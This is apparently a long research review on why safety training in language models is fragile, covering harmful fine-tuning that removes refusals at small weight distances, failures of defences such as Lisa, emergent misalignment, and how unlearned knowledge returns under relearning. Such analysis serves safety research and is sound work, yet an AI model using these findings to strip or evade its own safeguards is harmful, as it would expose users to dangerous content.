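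Safety may not have a fixed location in the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two studies in which researchers froze the weights that seemed most important for safety, and fine-tuning still weakened it. Springer and colleagues treat a random direction only as a baseline, because they expect real fine-tuning to depart from it. In their theory, the curvature of the loss bends even harmless training towards the directions to which safety is sensitive.

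### A basin that is wide one way and narrow another

*AsFT* measured the basin along two directions produced by training instead of random ones. The alignment direction runs from a base model, which has had no safety training, to the developer's safety-trained version. The harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful data produces. For each direction, *AsFT* recorded the largest change, on a relative scale, that left the model safe.

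| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They concluded that the basin is a narrow corridor along the alignment direction, and that moving perpendicular to it destroys safety. The measurements support the claim that the basin is narrow in the harmful direction, but not that perpendicular movement destroys safety in general. Harmful changes were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. But random changes were nearly perpendicular too, at 0.0085, and models tolerate large random changes. The harmful direction must therefore be dangerous for some reason other than being perpendicular.

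The same paper uses this idea to build a defence that penalises any movement at right angles to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2 to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The penalty cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy on the news task. A penalty on movement along the alignment direction did not help.

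The successful penalty may have worked because it restricted the direction in which the weights moved, or because it limited how far they moved. If nearly every possible movement is perpendicular to the alignment direction, penalizing perpendicular movement is much like limiting total distance. The unsuccessful penalty had almost nothing to act on, since the harmful changes barely moved the weights along the alignment direction.

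Unsafe weights may themselves sit in a narrow region. *Panacea* (2025) reports that adding random noise to a model after harmful fine-tuning made it safe again but worsened its performance. If random changes undo harmful training more easily than they undo safety training, harmful behaviour probably depends on more precise weights than safe behaviour does. Some of the recovery could also be lost ability, though, because a damaged model is worse at everything, including helping with harmful requests.

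### Random changes that improve a model

Random changes seem much more effective when the goal is to do better on an ordinary task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and scored 500 altered copies of each model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none of the copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched or beat the original, but 64% of the copies of the largest (32 billion) did. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

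One paper describes large pretrained models as surrounded by a thicket of task specialists. Most of the randomly altered copies were specialists, because a change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. The effect required pretraining, and random search around an untrained network achieved next to nothing.

To use the thicket, Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 altered copies, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training examples, and chose each answer by a vote among those 50. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computation.

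The 64% share doesn't necessarily contradict the d/n argument. Random changes should mostly miss the few directions that matter for maths, but they can still improve a score slightly. Suppose a score depended linearly on a single direction. Every random change is as likely as its exact opposite, so half of all random changes would improve the score, each by a tiny amount, and 64% is not far from half. The size of the gains is harder to explain this way, and Gan and Isola found that the share of copies beating the original by a fixed margin, such as five points, also grew with model size.

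Some of the gains also came only from fixing the format of answers. In a vote among 50 copies of a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 percentage points of the GSM8K score came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

### Do the gains come from the weights at all?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score. They added a random bonus or penalty to each word's score and kept it the same for every question. They repeated this many times to get many versions of the model that answered slightly differently, then selected among the versions and took a vote on the answers exactly as before.

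This raised the accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes reached 74.7% with the same number of candidates. Under the original study's settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six.

Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from diverse outputs, selection and voting. For strong models, diversity and voting were often enough. Randomly sampling answers from the unaltered OLMo model and taking a vote reached 77.7% on the same maths problems. Selection mattered more for weak models, whose typical answers were too unreliable for voting.

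This weakens the voting results more than it does the count of good neighbours, because the 64% figure describes single altered models, without voting. Dufour and colleagues also say their findings don't rule out useful structure in the weights. They tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, whereas the thicket was densest at 32 billion.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained 18 language models on 17 tasks by adding a vector to the internal activity at each layer, the same for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They infer that the models already had the ability and needed only a constant shift in their internal activity to use it.

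Each behaviour can be brought out by a range of pushes. Gröger and colleagues measured the width of that range for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning only the last word of the input, by scaling and rotating the trained push until the behaviour faded. Typically, at least half the gain survived when the push was between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained size, or up to 50 degrees off its trained direction.

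They also searched for the same behaviours with 300 random weight changes at several noise levels. Random search found improved copies for 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour in the widest quarter of regions, and for none in the narrowest quarter. It did not find the three behaviours with the narrowest regions in any model. Region width and the success of random search are only correlated (0.43, in the eight models where the search found anything), and they measured the widths in the model's internal activity, not in its weights. Still, the results are direct evidence that training can readily produce behaviours that random changes almost never produce.

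### What this implies for unsafe weights

None of the three thicket studies tested refusals. An attacker also needs to keep the model capable, and the studies suggest this is easy near the weights of a large pretrained model, because so many nearby settings of the weights perform as well as the original.

The existence of many better maths models close to the original weights doesn't imply that there are many unsafe ones nearby. Gan and Isola used noise a tenth as large as the noise that left refusals unchanged in most directions in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the same family. The results may differ because a maths score depends on details of format and on many choices between almost equally likely words, which a small change to the weights can alter. Safety training may make the model favour refusal by a much larger margin.

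Even if most random directions are safe, a few may not be. If 44 random directions are tested and none fails, we can claim with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are safe. The same test would probably miss unsafe directions if they made up only one in a thousand. Keeping the best 50 of 5,000 random copies is a way to find directions that rare, but none of these studies searched for lost refusals this way.

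Harmful compliance may resemble the narrow behaviours that Gröger and colleagues could produce by training but not by random changes to the weights. If so, unsafe weights are rare around a released model but may still lie very close to it. Harmful training at a fixed distance from the released weights can test more directly whether they do.

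## Safety lost at a fixed distance from the safe weights

A model can go from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering most of them without moving any further from its safety-trained weights. Lu and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty in the loss that grew with the L2 distance from the starting weights. They tested the model on 1,000 harmful requests it had not seen and had a separate moderation model judge the answers. After 60 steps, the L2 distance from the starting weights was 0.90, and 8% of the answers were harmful. After 600 steps, the distance was 0.88, and 73% were harmful.

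In a second run, they penalised changes in the model's internal activity at every layer instead of changes in its weights. The average change in activity stayed at about 35 between step 120 and step 480, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

Some defences, such as Lisa, limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights, on the assumption that a model stays safe if its weights stay close to the safe ones. Lu and colleagues tested Lisa against an attacker who mixes 10% harmful examples into the data for an ordinary task. Averaged over four tasks, Lisa cut harmful answers from 71% to 52%, and the task score fell from 78 to 74. On Qwen2.5-7B, where they averaged over several proportions of harmful data, it cut harmful answers from 69% to 35%. Limiting distance helps, but the model still often complies with harmful requests.

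### How near the unsafe weights are

Lu and colleagues say redundancy explains the jump from 8% to 73%. A model has so many weights that a huge number of settings lie at the same distance from the starting weights, and training can move among them without getting farther away. Two points that are each 0.9 from the starting weights can be up to 1.8 from each other, so the weights can keep changing while their distance from the start stays constant.

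The model was slightly further from the safe weights when it still refused, so distance can't explain the jump. Unsafe weights do exist within 0.88 of the safe ones, though, as the proximity explanation predicts. If that figure covers all eight billion weights, the typical change per weight is about 0.00001, a thousandth of the random noise that left refusals intact in a similar-sized model.

A tighter limit might have kept the model safe, but we can't tell from this experiment how tight it would have to be, because Lu and colleagues report only one penalty strength. That penalty was weak, adding less than 0.01 to the loss at a distance of 0.9.

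Lu and colleagues suggest that a distance limit tight enough to block harmful training would not leave room for useful training, because training the same model to classify film reviews moved its weights a distance of more than 2. However, they applied the distance penalty only to the harmful run. The model might have learned to classify reviews without going past 0.9 if that run had used the same penalty, and the harmful run might have gone past 2 without it.

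### Searching a random subspace

Lu and colleagues also restricted harmful training to small, randomly chosen parts of parameter space. In each weight matrix they trained, they let only the response to one random input direction change, which is called a rank-one change. All eight random choices they tried ended with more than 65% harmful answers. They concluded that harmful directions are everywhere, since a random search would almost certainly fail if they were rare.

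This is consistent with the finding that random changes to the weights leave refusals intact, because moving to a random point is very different from searching a random subspace for its best point. If a long, straight wire is stretched across a room, a randomly chosen point in the room will almost never lie on it, but a large flat sheet placed at random will usually cross it somewhere. Searching the whole sheet will then find the crossing.

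A rank-one restriction also leaves training with many numbers to adjust, about 1.4 million if Lu and colleagues applied it to every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B, as in their standard set-up. Training sets these numbers to lower the loss and corrects them at every step, whereas random noise sets them without using the loss.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, worked out how large a random subspace has to be. They considered a subspace that passes through the starting weights and asked when it is likely to contain a point with a loss of at most ε. The answer depends on how much of the view from the starting point the low-loss region fills. For a bowl-shaped loss, the number of dimensions needed is at most about

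Σ R² / (R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

where R is the distance to the bottom of the bowl and λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The sum runs over every direction, and rᵢ is how far the weights can move from the bottom in direction i before the loss exceeds ε. A steep direction, with rᵢ much smaller than R, adds almost 1 to the sum, while a flat one adds almost nothing.

Suppose a model has a million weights, and rᵢ is 0.1 in a hundred steep directions and 100 in all the others. If the bottom of the bowl is at distance 1, a random subspace of about 200 dimensions is enough. At distance 10, the bound rises to about 10,000. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking for the moon in a random direction, which works more often the closer the moon is. In their experiments on small image classifiers, a smaller random subspace was enough to reach high accuracy when they first trained all the weights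 for a few steps, which presumably brought the network closer to a solution.

So the eight successful runs don't favour the explanation that unsafe weights are easy for gradient descent to reach over the explanation that they are close. The runs suggest that a large share of the directions from the safe weights lead to unsafe ones, either because the unsafe weights are near or because they form a region that is wide in most directions.

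*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of dimensions needed depends on the direction of the solution as well as on distance and curvature. In the example above, suppose the bottom of the bowl is 10 away along one of the flat directions. Since rᵢ is 100 there, the starting weights are already inside the low-loss region and need no training. If the bottom is 10 away along a steep direction, the starting weights are far outside that region.

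These formulas concern whether a random subspace contains a solution. Cheng and colleagues point out that gradient descent may still not find it. Lu and colleagues prove only that moving a little from the starting point along almost any random direction can lower the harmful loss. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that training reaches a solution, so the evidence that it does is the eight runs.

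Harmful behaviour is also not the only kind that is easy to train in a random subspace. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the half of a LoRA update that reads the input can stay fixed at random values during ordinary fine-tuning, and that this can improve results on new data. If a pretrained model can learn most things this way, the eight runs show that it can learn harmful compliance this way too.

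Lu and colleagues also found that the eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01. They infer that there are many independent routes to unsafe behaviour, but this doesn't quite follow. For each matrix, the cosine similarity between two changes is the similarity of their random input directions multiplied by the similarity of the outputs the two runs learned. Random input directions are almost perpendicular, so the product is close to zero even if every run learned the same output. The eight runs may therefore have made much the same internal change, triggered by eight different features of the input.

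### No separate region for safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for a part of parameter space specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. If such a part existed, a defender could protect it and let fine-tuning change the rest.

They took the difference in weights between each base model and its safety-trained version, and found the strongest directions of that difference in every weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples. The same proportion of the weight change was along those directions in both cases. If the directions were specific to safety, the proportion should have been higher for harmful training.

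Movement in those directions had somewhat more effect than movement in random ones, but this was true of both maths training and harmful training. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the maths update that lay in the strongest directions, accuracy improved more than when they kept the part in an equal number of random directions. Harmful training likewise raised harmfulness more when they kept the strongest directions, although the gap could be small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions.

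They also tried to remove the harm from a model trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. Deleting the part of the update that lay in the strongest directions reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. The main directions of the harmful update overlapped most with those of the maths update, and less with those of the safety training it had undone.

This fits the redundancy that Lu and colleagues describe. If harmful training uses the same directions as ordinary training, blocking all of them also prevents ordinary learning, while harmful training can get around a block on only a few by using the rest.

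Harmful behaviour may still depend on a very small fraction of individual weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored every weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful answers, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero unless they also mattered for ordinary tasks. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights made models much less able to give harmful answers, even when a jailbreak stopped them from refusing. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often. The weights the researchers found using only malware requests also mattered for hate speech and physical harm.

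The two findings are compatible. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000 weights, which might hardly show up in the strongest directions of each matrix when they are scattered over hundreds of matrices. The studies also measure different things. Orgad and colleagues located weights that help produce harmful answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions that hold safety training.

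*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different refusal examples all point in nearly the same few directions. Gradients from maths problems might use many of the same directions, so this finding doesn't establish that there is a separate safety subspace.

Even when harmful behaviour depends on a few identifiable weights, fine-tuning can restore it after those weights are removed. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples, most of the ability to give harmful answers came back, though some models copied the form of a harmful answer without any usable content. Training could evidently adapt the remaining weights to do what the removed ones had done.

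### Narrow and general misalignment

Another group of researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This differs from losing refusals because the model gives harmful content that nobody asked for. The experiments described so far compare safe weights with unsafe ones, but this group compared two unsafe solutions to the same training problem and asked why training tends to produce one rather than the other.

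In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They wanted to compare this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives harmful answers only about medicine, but the narrow solution was hard to get.

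They first mixed in good advice from other fields, but the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task. They then succeeded by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

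The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, the model seemed misaligned only in the narrow domain it was trained on, but general misalignment appeared once the researchers scaled up the trained weight change. The model had learned general misalignment, and the weaker penalty had only kept the effect too small to see.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three set-ups. Two used LoRA, and the third trained a single vector that they added to the model's internal activity. They rescaled each trained change to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. They also tested stability by mixing noise into the change according to

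x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

where x is the trained change and y is noise perpendicular to it. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, so the noise turns the change in a new direction without making it longer. The test therefore keeps the size of the change fixed, much as Lu and colleagues did with their penalty.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
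| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Lowest loss on the medical data | lower | higher |
| Size of change that gives the lowest loss | usually smaller | usually larger |
| Rise in loss under the same noise | slower | faster |

The general solution is closer to the original model in its weights than the narrow solution is, but further from it in behaviour. Its KL divergence from the original was about twice as large, even on medical questions. This is what one would expect if the general solution changed the weights in a direction to which the model's outputs are especially sensitive.

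### Why training leaves the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues then took models that had already learned the narrow solution and trained them further without the KL penalty. The models became generally misaligned.

Distance from the current weights cannot explain this, because the model was already at the narrow solution and training moved it away. The most direct explanation is that the narrow weights minimised the medical loss and the penalty together, but not the medical loss alone, so once the penalty was removed, the gradient moved the weights elsewhere.

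The loss also had no high ridge between the two solutions, at least on the path that training took. The change worked in reverse too, as adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrowly misaligned. Neither solution trapped the model the way early training on blurred photographs trapped the image classifiers.

Oddly, the model that is harmful about everything does better at giving bad medical advice than the one that specialises in it. This is partly to be expected, because the general model is trained only to lower the medical loss, while the specialised one must also satisfy a penalty. The lower loss alone is therefore weak evidence that the general solution is easier. The smaller change and the greater resistance to noise are better evidence, because they don't follow so directly from the difference in training.

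In the discussion below the post, one of its authors gave another reason. A narrow model needs some internal test of whether a question is medical, and even rare failures of that test greatly increase the loss. Suppose the model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the other 5%, when it fails to recognise a medical question. Its average loss is 0.33. A model with no such test that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, although the probability it gives that answer is lower on average.

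A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming harmful on every topic. The objection remains unanswered because the researchers had not yet tested their explanation.

This comparison gives some support to both explanations of fragile safety. The general solution needs a smaller change in the weights, as the proximity explanation would predict. But the narrow solution also existed moderately farther away, and training moved away from it even when it started there. The loss at each solution and the direction it slopes between them seem to matter most. Even a perfect optimizer that searched all possible weights, regardless of distance, would reach the general solution if that solution had the lower loss.

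Changing the path of training made little difference in a related experiment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that was clearly less misaligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They trained only with LoRA, so other methods might give different results.

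Changing the starting weights made more difference. Orgad and colleagues identified a small set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and removed them before fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. The models still learned the harmful behaviour in the field they trained on, but it spread much less to other topics. Removing weights identified using one field often reduced the spread from another field too, while removing random weights did not. So without a few shared weights, fine-tuning can more easily reach a solution that keeps the harmful behaviour mostly within one field. This supports the idea that fine-tuning tends to produce general misalignment because it can reuse something that pretraining and safety training left in the model.

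That shared machinery is probably not what restores compliance with harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that help produce harmful answers, emergent misalignment did not fall. The results on narrow and general misalignment therefore show how training arrives at one solution rather than another, but they don't measure how easily it removes refusals.

General misalignment may also be narrower than the term implies. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model was more harmful on questions that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (cosine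 similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers can determine how quickly a misaligned model seems to recover. Details of the training data that have nothing to do with harm may therefore affect which solution is easiest to reach.

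## Image classifiers whose forgotten examples come back

The best experimental evidence that distance protects a model comes from small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to forget some of their training images, then checked how easily further training restored what they had forgotten. The models whose weights had moved furthest during forgetting were generally the hardest to restore.

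Researchers call this kind of forgetting "unlearning" and training that undoes it "relearning". The two correspond loosely to safety training and harmful fine-tuning.

### Forgetting five hundred aeroplanes

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues chose 500 photographs of aeroplanes as the forget set and used the other 49,500 as the retain set.

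Unlearning individual images has an exact standard of success, unlike unlearning a subject such as weapons. A model trained from the same random initial weights on only the retain set cannot have learned anything from the forget set. An unlearned model should behave like this retrained model and should not regain the forgotten images any more easily.

Siddiqui and colleagues picked unusual aeroplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The retrained model got slightly under half of them right. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to around 50%, including SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from its original predictions. A simple privacy test, which uses the loss to predict whether an image was in the training data, did little better than chance on most of the unlearned models.

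They then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten aeroplanes. Accuracy on those aeroplanes rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB and two other methods, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabelling, while the retrained model stayed just under 50%. The unlearned models must therefore have kept information about the aeroplanes that their predictions no longer showed. Accuracy recovered less when the researchers fine-tuned a SCRUB model on photographs it had never seen, so recovery is helped by training on images that the model originally learned alongside the forgotten ones.

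### Distance and the straight line between two models

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for a property of the weights that would predict which models resist relearning. They measured the L2 distance between the original model and each unlearned one. They also tested linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low all along the straight line between two sets of weights:

w(t) = (1 − t) × w_original + t × w_unlearned, for t from 0 to 1

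At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If the loss rises somewhere along the line, there is a barrier between the models.

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabelling moved the weights only a little, and there was no barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, which both train on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, resisted relearning better. They moved the weights further, and there was a barrier between the original model and the models they produced. There was also a barrier between the original model and the retrained one.

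Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance the more reliable predictor. They based this on plots comparing about a dozen methods, with one run of each, and did not calculate a correlation.

### Pushing the weights away on purpose

They then designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. Over 11 million weights, the noise has a length of about 66.
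- Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. Training lowers the loss on the retain set while increasing the L2 distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss halfway along the straight line to the original model, which creates a barrier.

After unlearning with Weight Distortion, fine-tuning on the retain set raised accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 aeroplanes to 59%, compared with 66% after Catastrophic Forgetting and nearly 100% after SCRUB. After only one epoch of unlearning with Weight Distortion, fine-tuning restored accuracy only to 61%, whereas Catastrophic Forgetting had not yet removed anything by that point.

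They repeated the test on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

| Method | Forgotten images, before relearning | Forgotten images, after training on the retain set | Ordinary test images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

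The two distance-based methods ended 15 to 20 points below SCRUB. But Weight Dist Reg had barely forgotten more than SCRUB before the attack, so its final score does not show that it kept forgotten images from returning.

The most resistant models were also the least accurate on ordinary test images. Weight Dist Reg no longer protected the model when the researchers took the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18 and used them on ResNet-34, a network about twice as large.

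CBFT created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it protected less than the other two methods. This is the main evidence that distance matters more than a barrier. However, CBFT gave substantial protection on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

### Does distance itself protect the model?

Weight Dist Reg changes distance directly, so the evidence goes beyond a correlation. But pushing the weights far away also damages what the model has learned, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Training on the retain set repairs what the model needs to classify that set, but it may not restore what the model learned from the forgotten aeroplanes. The protection could come from erasing that information, with distance as a side effect.

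Distance from the original weights cannot be enough to stop forgotten examples from coming back. Reordering the internal units in each layer of the SCRUB model would leave its outputs unchanged but move its weights far from the original ones, probably with a barrier on the straight line between the two models. Gradient descent would still take the same steps, with the units in a different order, so the model would relearn the aeroplanes just as fast.

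The proximity explanation depends on the distance to the nearest weights that recognise the forgotten images, and the original weights are only one such setting. Reordering the original model in the same way gives a copy that also recognises those images and is as close to the reordered model as the original was to the model before reordering.

The attack in these experiments also could not move the weights far. It ran for ten epochs, or about 3,900 steps if the batch size was the same as in the original training, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell to a tenth of that. If the optimizer was still Adam, no weight could move much more than 0.02 in total, even if every step pushed it the same way. Weight Distortion begins by moving a typical weight by about that much, so the attack could hardly have returned the model to its original weights, whatever the loss was in between.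 Siddiqui and colleagues also ran a 300-epoch attack, but they report it only for the retrained model and for methods that had already failed. Distance may have protected the models only against an attacker who takes small steps.

An experiment with small language models supports the idea that how quickly a model relearns something depends on what remains in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs almost matched. When trained on Korean again, this copy learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A second copy, which started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved almost identically before relearning, so the difference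 must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which they damaged an unlearned model's weights before training it to copy its own earlier outputs:

w_damaged = (1 − α) × w + α × β × N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. More damage made the model more resistant but took more training to repair. The method is close to Weight Distortion and has the same ambiguity, because raising α both moves the weights further and destroys more of what they contain.

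### The dispute over language models

Rosati and colleagues turned to curvature partly because earlier attempts to increase distance had failed. Those attempts used gradient ascent, which trains a model to have a higher loss on unwanted text. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other text, was one of the defences that failed in their own tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had cut the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology to 23%, but about 70 steps of relearning at a learning rate of 0.00001 brought it back to 62%. GradDiff did slow relearning compared with the least resistant methods, which took about 23 steps.

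This conflicts less with the image experiments than it seems, because Rosati and colleagues mean the distance from the released weights to a harmful solution, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance to the original model. Gradient ascent also doesn't necessarily move the weights far, so its failure is weak evidence about methods that do.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested whether distance from the original model predicts resistance in language models. They made Llama models forget invented personal profiles, then fine-tuned them on both the forgotten and the retained profiles. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of a text that a model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. These are the results for a model with about a billion weights that had to forget a tenth of the profiles:

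| Method | Distance from the original | Rise in extraction strength after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forgotten profiles | 3.3 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.3 | 0.453 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.300 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.644 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | 0.144 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111.3 | 0.059 |

NPO lowers the probability of unwanted answers, RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on unwanted text, and the two pruning methods set selected weights to zero.

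The retrained model resisted best although it was far closer to the original than either pruned model, so resistance does not require a large distance. Gradient ascent moved the weights less than half as far as retraining did. The pruned models moved furthest and resisted better than the other unlearned models, as Siddiqui and colleagues would predict. But pruning also removes parts of the model, so this result again cannot separate the effect of distance from that of erasure.

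Across 30 unlearned models, the correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that distance predicted resistance perfectly. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when models made with Forget-Retain Pruning, Chen and colleagues' own method, were excluded. They also compared the two pruning methods at nearly equal distances, 120.1 and 122.8. Extraction strength rose by 0.144 for Selective Pruning and 0.049 for Forget-Retain Pruning, though the Forget-Retain Pruning model had also lost more of its general ability.

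Their explanation for the difference fits the reachability account. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is the error signal at its output multiplied by the activity at its input, so a weight does not change if its input is inactive on the attacker's data. Forget-Retain Pruning removes weights whose inputs are more active on forgotten text than on retained text. Training on retained text therefore does little to restore them, even if their old values are close. This protection weakens when the attacker also has the forgotten text. After ten epochs on both kinds of text, extraction strength reached 0.75 for Forget-Retain Pruning, 1.00 for RMU and 0.37 for the retrained model.

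One of their results supports the distance explanation more strongly. GradDiff moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 507, further than any other method they tried on that model. The model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell from 58% to about 25%, or chance, and training on retained data raised it only to 28%. Chen and colleagues exclude this model from their ranking as degenerate, but it scored 73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79% for the reference model and 67% for the model they pruned with their own method. They did not attack it with the forgotten data, so a stronger attack might have succeeded.

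Moving the Qwen model's weights a long way did not by itself make the model forget. Adding random noise with a length of 404 to the weights left its accuracy on cyberattack questions at 56%, so there was almost nothing to relearn.

A model can also appear resistant because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little only because their general behaviour had collapsed. This probably doesn't explain the image results, because the resistant classifiers lost only a few points of test accuracy.

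### What curved paths add

Training does not follow straight lines, so a barrier on the straight line between two models may not matter if there is a way around it. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, searched for curved paths between pairs of unlearned models:

w(t) = (1 − t)² × w₁ + 2t(1 − t) × w₁₂ + t² × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two models, and w₁₂ is an extra set of weights that bends the path between them. w₁₂ was trained to keep the loss low on the retain set and high on the forget set along the whole path.

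Many pairs of unlearned models were connected. In some tests on classifiers, a curve connected two models when a straight line did not, for example when only one of them had seen its training examples in a planned order. A barrier on the straight line is therefore weak evidence that training cannot get from one model to another. However, Cheng and Amiri did not look for curves from an unlearned model back to the original, which is the route relearning would have to take.

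The researchers followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one and found that forgetting is spread unevenly along it. The model can behave much like the original for most of the way and then forget quickly. If forgetting began four fifths of the way along, an attacker would have to go back only a fifth of the distance. The full distance to the original can therefore be much greater than the distance relearning has to cover.

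Being connected to the retrained model doesn't guarantee that a model resists recovery either. NPO was the only method whose models had a smooth straight path to the retrained model, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, NPO models recovered far more than retrained models did.

Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of five models, two unlearned with NPO and three from the curve between them. The averaged model resisted relearning better than an ordinary NPO model. Cheng and Amiri think this is because the loss is smoother around it. An average cannot be further from the original model than the furthest model in it, so greater distance is probably not the reason, unless the curve bends away from the original.

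Barriers may matter less in larger models. After unlearning 10% of the data, the largest barrier between two unlearned models fell from 2.9 with one billion weights to zero with eight billion. Chen and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and 42 of their unlearned language models. They found barriers only for four models made with Selective Pruning.

### From forgotten images to refusals

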